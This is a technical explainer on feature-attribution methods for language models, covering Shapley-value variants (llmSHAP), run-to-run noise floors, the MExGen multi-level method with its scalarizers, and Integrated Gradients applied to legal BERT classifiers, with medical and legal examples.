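A list of four symptoms is enough to show why the sliding window fails. Suppose the list is yellow skin, yellow eyes, fatigue and fever, and the model names hepatitis if it sees either of the first two. Let the value be 1 if it names hepatitis and 0 otherwise. The first window contains yellow skin, yellow eyes and fatigue. Yellow skin and yellow eyes each get one half, as they should. The second window contains yellow eyes, fatigue and fever, while yellow skin stays in the prompt. The model therefore names hepatitis whatever the program removes, and yellow eyes gets 0. Its average over the two windows is one quarter:

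$$\phi_{\text{skin}}=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_{\text{eyes}}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+0\right)=\tfrac14$$

The two symptoms have the same effect on the model but get different scores, which violates symmetry. The scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1, which violates efficiency. Swapping the two symptoms in the list would also swap their scores, even if the model ignored the order. If they were first and last in the list, no window would contain both, and each would score 0.

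This matters for medical records because related findings often appear in different places, and a window can reveal that two facts are interchangeable only if they are close together.

### What random answers do to the axioms

The efficiency axiom holds because most of the terms in the Shapley formula cancel. Take a list of two symptoms, fever (F) and rash (R). The value of "fever alone" appears with a plus sign in the score for fever and with a minus sign in the score for rash. If both terms come from the same stored answer, they cancel. The plain variant calls the model separately for each, so it may get two different values, $v_1(F)$ and $v_2(F)$. The sum of the two scores is then

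$$\phi_F+\phi_R=\bar v(FR)-\bar v(\varnothing)+\tfrac12\bigl[v_1(F)-v_2(F)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v_1(R)-v_2(R)\bigr]$$

where a bar marks the average of two calls. If "fever alone" gives a similarity of 0.60 on one call and 0.52 on the other, the scores add up to 0.04 too much. Both calls draw from the same distribution of answers, so the errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the whole calculation. Efficiency therefore holds in expectation, but a user who runs the program once gets one draw, with whatever error it happens to contain.

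Caching fixes the sum by using a single answer for each coalition, but Naudot and colleagues point out that users may then think the model is less random than it is. Suppose a symptom has no effect on the model's probabilities. The stored answers with and without it may still differ by chance, and the cached variant will then give the symptom a nonzero score. This doesn't break the null player axiom, because the symptom does add something to the stored values. The axioms hold exactly for the answers in the cache, but a second run would fill the cache with different ones.

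Another option is to call the model several times for each coalition and average the results. Naudot and colleagues say that this makes the scores more stable but does not restore efficiency. That is true if the program draws new answers each time a coalition comes up, but storing the averages and reusing them would restore efficiency. The plain variant already makes enough calls for this, since with ten symptoms it evaluates every coalition ten times, once in the calculation for each symptom. Averaging those ten values and using the average everywhere would satisfy efficiency exactly and cut the random error in each score by about two thirds, without extra calls.

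### How closely the shortcuts agreed

Naudot and colleagues used the plain variant as their "gold standard". For each list, they measured the cosine similarity between each method's vector of scores and the plain variant's. The cached variant's agreement with the plain variant was the most stable across lists of different lengths. Leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated notably, and the sliding window's stability was between the two. They conclude that shrinking the window does not make the scores proportionally worse.

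Naudot and colleagues also timed the methods on lists of four to ten symptoms, with two runs for each length. The time grew exponentially for the plain and cached variants and roughly in line with the number of symptoms for the other two. The sliding window's time dipped slightly for the longest lists, probably because of network delays and differences in answer length. With ten symptoms, caching cuts the number of calls by a factor of ten, but that number still doubles with each added symptom. A list of twenty would need more than a million calls with caching and 144 with windows of three. Each call also takes more computation with models that write out long reasoning before they answer, which Naudot and colleagues describe as a growing difficulty.

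Cosine similarity is a lenient way to compare scores. If one method gives four symptoms scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.25, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, the methods rank different symptoms first, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a method whose scores were all half the correct size would still get a 1. The comparison therefore cannot detect most violations of the efficiency axiom, although the paper is mainly about the axioms.

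The plain variant serves as the gold standard, but its results also vary from run to run because the model's answers vary. The cached variant uses the same formula and value function, so the two differ only because of this variation. Their agreement therefore measures repeatability and is the right baseline for judging the faster methods. If the sliding window agrees with the plain variant almost as well as the cached variant does, most of its disagreement may be due to chance.

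All four variants also depend on a single reference answer. If the model would name hepatitis six times out of ten and gallstones the other four, either could become the reference, and a symptom that points to hepatitis would count toward the reference answer in one run and against it in another. Testing more coalitions doesn't help, because every coalition is compared with the same reference. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful method for randomly sampled answers, which prompts the model 500 times, takes the most frequent answer as the reference, and re-scores that answer instead of generating new ones. This suits short answers better than long ones, which rarely come out the same twice.

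The four variants share a value function and therefore its errors, so two sets of scores can agree without either being faithful. A test with a known answer would be more informative. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* includes one for FeatureSHAP, a similar method that scores parts of programming prompts. The researchers added irrelevant features to the prompts and checked their scores. The median was 0 for FeatureSHAP on every model, compared with 0.127 to 0.177 for random scores. A similar test for llmSHAP would add an irrelevant item, such as "owns a bicycle", to the list of symptoms and check its score.

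Another limitation is that Naudot and colleagues used only one model, so the scores may not carry over to others. They say they wanted only to illustrate their theoretical results. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores carry over between models, using eleven models that answered true-or-false questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the odds of "true" against "false" changed. For a typical pair of models, one model's scores explained about 45% of the variation in the other's. Random variation between runs accounted for almost none of the remaining variation, since even the noisiest pair could in principle have reached 91%.

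The scores can also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the eleven models, gave identical results in five repeat runs, but these had a correlation of only 0.925 with its results from two months earlier, because Google had changed something. A hospital that keeps an attribution on file would need to record the model and date with it. The llmSHAP software has changed too, and can now score a whole image as one feature, according to a Hacker News post by Naudot (username filipn9).

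### A temperature of zero does not remove the randomness

Naudot and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of setting the temperature to 0, along with a fixed seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. They rightly put "deterministic" in quotation marks when describing these settings, because the settings don't guarantee identical output.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to gpt-4o-mini 20 to 30 times each at a temperature of 0. The number of different answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, or roughly five to seven per prompt. Most differed only slightly, with an average word overlap of 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different and the overlap fell to 0.52. The study is small and compares only wording, but it shows that the same prompt can produce different text even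 at a temperature of 0.

The variation comes partly from how computers add numbers. They round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites work that also traces the variation partly to rounding under changing batch sizes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

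How much this matters depends on what the value function measures. In a check described in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, eight model configurations diagnosed 192 short case descriptions at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and the diagnoses agreed 97.5% of the time. Most answers were limited to 50 tokens, and the researchers compared only the diagnosis.

Longer answers vary more. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), gpt-4.1-mini, the model that Naudot and colleagues used, answered the same set of clinical questions in three rounds under identical settings and wrote 625, 655 and 595 sentences. An embedding covers the whole answer, including any explanation and advice around the disease name, so llmSHAP measures this variation too. A value function that checked only whether the two answers named the same disease would remove much of this variation, but it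 would also ignore changes in the advice.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the amount by which a model's answers to an unchanged prompt differ from one another. An attribution score below it can't be interpreted, because the model could have produced the same difference with nothing removed. To measure the floor, the program sends the full prompt several times before removing any symptoms, computes the similarity of each answer to the reference answer, and records the average and the spread.

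*DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, gives a simple rule for reading the result. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, two single runs count as different only when the gap between them exceeds about

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt2$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because both runs are random, and 1.96 sets the limit that chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time.

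The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers the full list of four symptoms 20 times, and the answers' similarity to the reference averages 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The program then removes each symptom once.

| Symptom removed | Similarity to the reference | Drop from 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow skin | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Fever | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Fatigue | 0.90 | 0.04 |
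| Headache | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The limit would be 0.083 for a comparison of two single runs. Here it falls to 0.060 because one side is an average of 20 runs, which is more precise. Yellow skin is far above this limit, fever is just above it, and fatigue and headache are below it.

The result for fever is still doubtful. With four symptoms and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Dividing the 5% by the number of symptoms, a standard correction, raises the limit to 0.077, and fever no longer exceeds it. Collecting 20 answers for each shortened list, which would take 100 calls in total, would lower the corrected limit to 0.024 and could show that fatigue has a real effect too.

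In this example, the baseline should be 0.94 rather than 1, which is the reference answer's similarity to itself. A program that used 1 as the value of the full list would give fatigue a score of 0.10 and headache 0.05, scores that mostly reflect ordinary variation in wording.

Shapley scores are less noisy than leave-one-out scores because they average over many coalitions. With ten symptoms, one answer per coalition and the same $\sigma$ throughout, the random error in a Shapley score is about $0.2\sigma$, compared with $1.4\sigma$ for the difference between two single answers. But Shapley scores are often smaller too, because interchangeable symptoms share the credit, and averaging over coalitions doesn't correct for a reference answer that happens to be atypical.

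Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turned the same idea into a formal test that does not need a reference answer:

1. The model answers the original prompt and the changed prompt several times each.
2. The program computes the embedding similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, which shows how much the answers vary anyway.
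3. It does the same for every pair made up of one original and one changed answer, and measures how far the two sets of similarities differ.
4. It shuffles all the answers into two random groups and measures the difference again, many times over. If few of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the change to the prompt probably had an effect.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. With GPT-4, the measured difference was between 0.20 and 0.25 for four medical roles, none of them significant, and 0.32 for "comedian", which was highly significant. Without a measurement of the noise floor, a difference of 0.2 would look like a modest effect. The test does not catch everything, as "Robot from the future" gave only 0.15 although they had expected that role to change the answers. A non-significant result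 means that the test found no change of meaning that the embeddings could register.

A floor measured on one patient may be wrong for another. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports on a system that reviewed each patient's medication ten times. The results were highly consistent for only 14.2% of patients and very inconsistent for 5.3%. The number of repeats also matters. *DecoyCount* pools its estimates because three repeats of one configuration are too few to rely on. By contrast, *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* describes 100 runs for every combination of case, prompt and model, a total of 912,000 answers.

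Repeating the unchanged prompt may also set the noise floor too low. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models that call software tools and found that altering the prompt caused more variation than rerunning it. At a temperature of 0, reruns changed the result on only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks. Nicholson saw the same pattern with gpt-4o-mini, whose average word overlap fell from 0.89 to 0.63 when the prompts contained synonyms or small rewordings. Removing a symptom always alters the prompt, so some of the resulting change may have nothing to do with that symptom. Shuffling the list would give llmSHAP a stricter floor, because it alters the prompt but keeps every symptom.

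Even above the floor, the order of small scores is not very reliable. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated their leave-one-out scoring for GPT-4.1, the correlation between runs was 0.958 for the scores but only 0.858 for their ranks. They found a similar gap with GPT-4o and attribute it to the many scores near zero, whose order changes from run to run. A ranking of ten symptoms by importance may therefore be reliable for the first two or three and close to arbitrary for the rest.

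## Attribution over long documents: MExGen

llmSHAP needs about a thousand model calls to score ten symptoms, while a hospital record or a commercial contract can run to thousands of words. MExGen, which researchers from Harvard and IBM presented in 2025, cuts the cost by scoring whole sentences first. It then scores phrases or words, but only inside the sentences that matter most.

A contract of 100 sentences with 25 words each has 2,500 words. Leave-one-out needs 2,501 calls to score every word, and each call processes almost the whole contract again. A contract twice as long needs twice as many calls on twice as much text, so the work at least quadruples. Shapley values need far more calls. The usual way to estimate them is to shuffle the words and add them one at a time, so 100 shuffles of 2,500 words take about 250,000 calls, or almost three days at one call per second. In *TextGenSHAP*,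 Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) timed this procedure on questions about ten retrieved documents. With 100 shuffles on one data-centre graphics card, explaining a single answer took 12 to 20 hours.

Removing one word from a 2,500-word contract usually leaves a summary almost unchanged, so even with unlimited computing time, most word scores would be too small to distinguish from noise.

### From sentences to phrases and words

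Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, describe a procedure that works from large features to small ones:

1. The program splits the document into sentences and scores each one.
2. It selects the sentences with the highest scores.
3. It splits those sentences into phrases or words, keeps the other sentences whole, and scores this mixed set of features.

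In the example contract, step 1 takes 101 calls with leave-one-out, including one for the full text. If the program then splits three sentences into their 75 words, the mixed set has 172 features and needs 172 more calls. The total is 273 instead of 2,501.

Step 2 has two settings, a cap on the number of sentences the program splits and a minimum score a sentence needs to be split. For the smallest model in the summarization tests, the cap was three, and a sentence usually had to score at least two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. For larger models, the program split the top-scoring quarter of the sentences. For question answering, it split only the top-scoring sentence. An exception in any other sentence of a contract would keep a single score for the whole sentence, even if the answer depended on one word of it.

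The program finds phrases by analysing the grammar of each sentence, cutting it into pieces of up to ten words, and rejoining fragments that belong together, such as the parts of a noun phrase. "No known allergy" would probably stay in one piece, so the program would not reverse its meaning by deleting only "no". The program can still delete "no" alone when it splits a sentence into single words, as it did for question answering.

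### Three algorithms whose cost grows linearly

MExGen can compute the scores in three ways. In each, the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of features. The simplest is leave-one-out (LOO).

C-LIME is a version of LIME that needs less computation. LIME, a 2016 method, gets its scores from a fitted linear equation, as gSMILE does. It typically tests thousands of shortened inputs and may remove any number of features at once. C-LIME tests about five or ten shortened inputs per feature and removes at most two or three features at a time, so every shortened document stays close to the original.

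L-SHAP is a local version of the Shapley value. To score feature $s$, it removes only $s$ and its near neighbours. Let $N$ be the set of neighbours and $K$ the largest number of them that it removes together:

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A\subseteq N,\;|A|\le K}\binom{|N|}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl[v(X\setminus A)-v(X\setminus (A\cup\{s\}))\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the loss from removing $s$ when the features in $A$ are already gone. With two neighbours on each side and $K=2$, there are 11 possible sets $A$, so each feature needs at most 22 calls, however long the document is. Leave-one-out, the cases with one neighbour missing and the cases with two missing each get a third of the weight.

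All three algorithms have trouble with facts that appear twice. Suppose a record mentions a penicillin allergy on page 1 and again on page 9. LOO gives both sentences 0, as before. L-SHAP does too, because it never removes two sentences that far apart at the same time. C-LIME could remove both, but a record of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs. If C-LIME tests 1,000 shortened records, each with at most three sentences removed, it is more likely than not that none of them omits both allergy sentences.

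When a method works from sentences down to words, an error like this carries over to the next round. The program doesn't split either allergy sentence, so the words in them never get individual scores. MExGen used only LOO in the first round for its larger models, whichever algorithm it used afterwards.

### Scalarizers: turning an answer into a number

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a value function a scalarizer. They compared six:

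| Scalarizer | What it measures | Needs the explained model's token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens | Yes |
| Sim | Embedding similarity of the new answer and the reference answer | No |
| BERT | BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two answers using embeddings that depend on context | No |
| BART | BARTScore, the probability that a second model gives to the reference answer when its input is the new answer | No |
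| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, but follows the code of SHAP, a widely used software library | No |
| Log NLI | Entailment score, here bidirectional and on a logarithmic scale | No |

Log Prob uses re-scoring, and the other five use regeneration. Log Prob needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because shortening the input can make the original wording so unlikely that its tokens no longer appear in a list of the few most likely ones. BART and SUMM also use token probabilities, but they get them from a small second model that the user can run locally.

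With the text-only scalarizers, someone other than the developer can compute the attribution scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a developer could choose the shortened inputs to hide undesirable behaviour, and suggest that a separate party compute the scores. A hospital or a court-appointed expert would need only permission to send prompts to the model.

The formula for Log Prob, where the reference answer has $\ell$ tokens, is

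$$v(S)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},S)$$

Averaging makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it also dilutes a change in a single word. Suppose a 50-token summary contains "no", and deleting one sentence of the record cuts the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.01. The probabilities of the other tokens hardly change, because the model computes them with "no" already in place. The average log-probability falls by 0.09. If deleting another sentence halves the probability of ten tokens of ordinary phrasing, the average falls by 0.14. The second sentence gets the higher score, although the first determined whether the summary reported or denied a finding.

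### How far the scalarizers agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed scores for the same answers with all six scalarizers and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In one comparison, a small summarization model called DistilBART summarized news articles and C-LIME supplied the scores. The correlation was 0.95 between BART and SUMM and 0.91 between BERT and Sim. Log Prob correlated less strongly with the others, at 0.43 to 0.58, and was closest to BERT and Sim.

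The same scores agree more closely when compared by cosine similarity. In a question-answering test with C-LIME, the cosine similarity between Log Prob's scores and those of the text-only scalarizers ranged from 0.82 to 0.86, while the rank correlations were only 0.37 to 0.39. This is probably because one sentence contains the answer and gets a large score from every scalarizer, which is enough for a high cosine, while the other sentences get small scores whose order varies by scalarizer.

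The paper's claim that some text-only scalarizers give explanations close to those from log probabilities is therefore fair for the top few features but not for the full ranking. The paper also recommends Log Prob where probabilities are available, because scores based on it did well whichever scalarizer was used to evaluate them.

### The automated tests

The tests used two news summarization datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. None of the data was medical or legal. The models ranged from DistilBART, with 306 million parameters, to Flan-UL2, with 20 billion. Each combination of model and dataset had 500 or 1,000 examples.

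Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated the scores with perturbation curves. They ranked the features by score per token, removed the top ones, and measured how far the output moved from the reference answer. They repeated this with more and more features until a fifth of the tokens were gone. The area under the curve is larger when a method ranks the most influential text first.

The main baseline was PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP library, which divides a text into spans and computes Shapley-type scores for them. It was allowed at least as many model calls as MExGen. Areas are comparable only within a row:

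| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | LOO | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
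| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. LOO came close to the more elaborate algorithms with far fewer calls, which suggests that much of MExGen's advantage comes from splitting the text at sensible places and refining the top sentences. For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B, the results are close partly because all three versions used LOO to choose the sentences.

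The choice of algorithm still matters. A second baseline, CaptumLIME, applies ordinary LIME and can use the same sentences and phrases as MExGen. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could run it only for DistilBART on XSUM, where MExGen's C-LIME did clearly better with the same features and no more model calls.

In the table, the same scalarizer produced the scores and measured the result, so any blind spot in the scalarizer affects both. The researchers partly addressed this by computing C-LIME scores with BERT and measuring the result with Log Prob. C-LIME could still beat PartitionSHAP, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend entirely on using the same scalarizer for both steps. However, neither scalarizer reliably gives extra weight to a changed "no" or "must", so this check provides little evidence about edits that change the meaning.

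They also asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary each had just written. For Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, C-LIME's area on XSUM was 18.9 with Log Prob, twice the 9.5 for the model's own ranking. With BART as the scalarizer, the gap was smaller, with C-LIME at 15.4 and the model's ranking at 12.4. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer on CNN/Daily Mail, where its own ranking scored 13.5, the same as LOO and slightly below C-LIME's 14.1. Asking the model takes one call, so it may be a reasonable first check for a large model.

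### What users preferred

Eighty-eight machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared highlighted versions of ten XSUM articles, with summaries by DistilBART. 57% said the BERT scalarizer better explained how the model had produced the summary, while 35% chose Log Prob. For general preference, 64% chose BERT and 31% chose Log Prob. One possible reason is that Log Prob credits text that affected only the summary's exact wording, and such highlights can look arbitrary.

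Users also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had done about equally well in the automated tests. They showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, even though C-LIME's area for the same model and dataset was 13.6 and PartitionSHAP's was 9.4. People evidently can't tell from the highlights which method is more faithful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perceived fidelity, which is a weaker standard.

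The practitioners were also divided on the size of the features. About 56% preferred a mix of sentences and phrases, and 44% preferred sentences alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose the features themselves. Participants in its user study found the explanations more useful than those from PartitionSHAP or MExGen. Neither result shows what a clinician or a lawyer would want, since reading a news summary carries little risk.

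### Three other approaches to long inputs

TextGenSHAP, from 2023, also starts with whole documents and moves down to sentences and words, but it saves further time by reusing earlier answers. The model often gives the same answer to different shortened inputs, so the program stores past answers in a tree and checks them all in a single run. It generates a new answer word by word only if none of them fits. On two models from Google's T5 family, Enouen and colleagues cut the time per explanation from 12–20 hours to about an hour or less. Using ten shuffles instead of 100 cut the larger model's time from two hours to five minutes. The shortcut suits short factual answers better than long clinical summaries, which the model seldom repeats word for word. Users also have to run the model on their own hardware.

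ContextCite, the 2024 method that deletes random sets of sentences and fits a weighted sum to the results, differs from C-LIME mainly in deleting more at a time. If each sentence has a 50% chance of being deleted, about a quarter of the shortened records will lack both mentions of the penicillin allergy. The fit can then detect the mentions' shared influence, which C-LIME would probably miss. However, the model receives records with about half their sentences missing, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite research in which staying close to the original input made such scores more accurate. Unlike MExGen, ContextCite also scores text at only one level, usually sentences.

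*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values for single tokens without deleting anything from the model's input. It stores every token of the document with an embedding of the words before it. To explain one token of the answer, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text that precedes that token. Each passage votes for its own next token, and closer matches count for more. The value function is 1 if the answer's token wins the vote and 0 otherwise, which is simple enough that computing time grows only with the square of the number of tokens, instead of doubling with each one. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–23% on two tests of token-level attribution. However, the scores explain the vote, which may differ from what the language model did. Only a token identical to the one in the answer can help it win, so if the record uses "breathlessness"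 and the summary uses "dyspnoea", "breathlessness" can't get a positive score.

### Sentences help a reader predict the model, and single words do not

One practical way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth describe such a test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026). They gave three models 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages and used MExGen, with L-SHAP and Log Prob, to find the most influential sentence and word for each answer. A separate judge model, GPT-5-mini, received the question and answer and predicted the original model's answer to another question about the same passage, once without the explanation and once with it.

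The table gives the change in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation shown to the judge | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
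| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

For Llama-3-8B, the top word corrected 58 predictions and made 62 correct ones wrong. It added little because it could repeat part of the answer, which the judge had already seen. For example, when asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the top word was "Arthur". The top sentence described Woolf's invention and its date, which could help with another question.

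The gain from quoted sentences may be weaker evidence about the model than it seems. Hong and Roth describe the judge as seeing the passage, but their printed prompts do not include it. If they used those prompts, a quoted sentence gave the judge part of the missing text. Random sentences from the passage also raised accuracy for Llama-3-8B by about 4.5 points. The other 12 points or so depended on choosing the right sentence, which might simply contain more useful facts. The step-by-step reasoning has a similar problem, because Llama-3-8B's reasoning still added an average of 18.2 points when the judge had to predict the other two models.

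The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain from the top sentence for Llama-3-8B fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The top word again did not help, with a change of −0.1 points.

The word scores could still be correct despite these results, because a word can have a large influence on an answer and yet give a reader little information on its own. Suppose a tool highlights "warfarin" as the reason a summary warns of bleeding. The patient might take warfarin, have stopped it last year or have refused it, and the doctor has to read the sentence in the record to find out. Similarly, a lawyer who sees "terminate" highlighted in a contract can't tell from that word alone which party may terminate or on what conditions.

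A tool for clinicians or lawyers should therefore highlight at least the whole sentence. It could also mark the most influential word within it, but the evidence for this is mixed. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, adding the top word to the top sentence reduced the gain for all three models, while with DeepSeek-R1 it made almost no difference. Hong and Roth did not test human readers, who might react differently.

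Sentence scores cannot isolate the effect of a single word. A lawyer who suspects that an answer does not reflect the word "unless" needs to test that word, for example by removing the exception, asking the model again, and reading both answers in full.

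## Gradient attribution on legal language and on generated answers

MExGen and most of the earlier methods remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Gradient attribution keeps every word and uses the model's equations to calculate how strongly the output responds to each one. The best-known gradient method is Integrated Gradients, from 2017. Researchers working on legal text have used it mainly with classifiers. The scores are harder to interpret for generated text, because the model's own earlier words are part of its input.

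### From a blank input to the real one

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can calculate the gradient of any output score with respect to each of those numbers. The calculation requires the model's weights, so users can apply gradient attribution to models they can download, but not to closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

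The gradient at the real input can be misleading on its own. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ would get no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients solves this by starting from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. It moves from there to the real input in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

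$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output score, $x$ the real input, $x'$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the position on the line from $x'$ to $x$. For text, the usual baseline is all-zero embeddings, so at $\alpha=0.5$ every word's embedding is multiplied by one half. A program approximates the integral, usually in 20 to 300 steps, then adds the results across each token's embedding to get one score per token.

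The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness and corresponds to the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value. In simple cases, the two methods also give the same scores. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The malaria example, in which the model needs both a fever and a trip, is $F=x_1x_2$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ along the line and averages one half. The allergy example, in which either statement is enough, is $F=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $1-x_2$, which equals $1-\alpha$ along the line and also averages one half. The gradient at the full input alone gives each feature 1 in the malaria example and 0 in the allergy example, the same scores as leave-one-out.

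Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also give different results. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

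Integrated Gradients takes relatively little compute on long documents. For a 2,500-word contract, it needs 300 gradient calculations when run with 300 steps, while leave-one-out needs 2,501 model calls. Each gradient calculation does take more compute than an ordinary model call.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. The path is a concern with text because no one could type a sentence whose words all have half their strength. Nguyen cites two later versions of the method that take other paths and give different scores.

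### What Belew found in four legal classifiers

Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, applied Integrated Gradients to four models on two legal tasks. The models classify text rather than generate it. All four are versions of BERT with 110 million parameters and differ mainly in their training text.

The first task was to detect sentences in which a court overrules earlier law, such as one that ends "disapprove the decisions of the fourth district". Lawyers identified the positive examples, and the test set had 400 sentences. In the second task, CaseHOLD, the model read a passage that cites an earlier case and chose which of five statements described that case's holding (what the court decided). The wrong options resembled the right one. The test set had 5,314 questions.

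The table gives each model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) and the sum of its attribution scores for each example, averaged across examples.

| Model | Training text | F1, overruling | F1, holdings | Attribution sum, overruling | Attribution sum, holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Wikipedia | 0.962 | 0.620 | 0.54 | −3.53 |
| LegalBERT | Wikipedia, then US court decisions | 0.970 | 0.681 | 0.62 | −1.35 |
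| CustomLegalBERT | US court decisions | 0.970 | 0.687 | 1.84 | −0.62 |
| nlpaueb | Legislation, court cases and contracts | 0.965 | 0.661 | 1.63 | −0.05 |

Belew points out that the sums roughly track how much legal text each model was trained on. In the holdings task, the sums for BERT and LegalBERT also tended to be negative when the model was right and positive when it was wrong. Belew could not explain why the models with the least legal training showed this pattern most clearly.

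The sums are hard to interpret. By completeness, each should equal the model's score for the text minus its score for the baseline. If that score were a probability, no sum could exceed 1, but one overruling example has a sum of 5.48. Belew may have used the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the holdings task, the model scores each option separately and picks the highest, so adding the same amount to all five scores doesn't change its choice. A correct option could therefore have a negative sum and still be picked. The sums also depend on each model's score for the baseline, so a larger sum does not mean that a model relies more on the legal wording.

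Belew's main finding is that most of the differences between the models come from their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. BERT and LegalBERT share a tokenizer made for general English. It splits "appellant" into two pieces, "inadmissible" into four ("ina", "dm", "iss" and "ible") and "preponderance" into four. CustomLegalBERT's vocabulary was built from court decisions but has no tokens for full stops, commas, brackets or the section sign (§), so these are replaced with a marker for unknown text. The nlpaueb model has no single token for "recognizing", which often introduces a holding.

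These differences affect what an attribution can show. A score for "ina" combines the negative prefix of "inadmissible" with the first letter of "admissible", so readers cannot tell how much the negation mattered. In CustomLegalBERT, an important comma would appear only as an unknown symbol.

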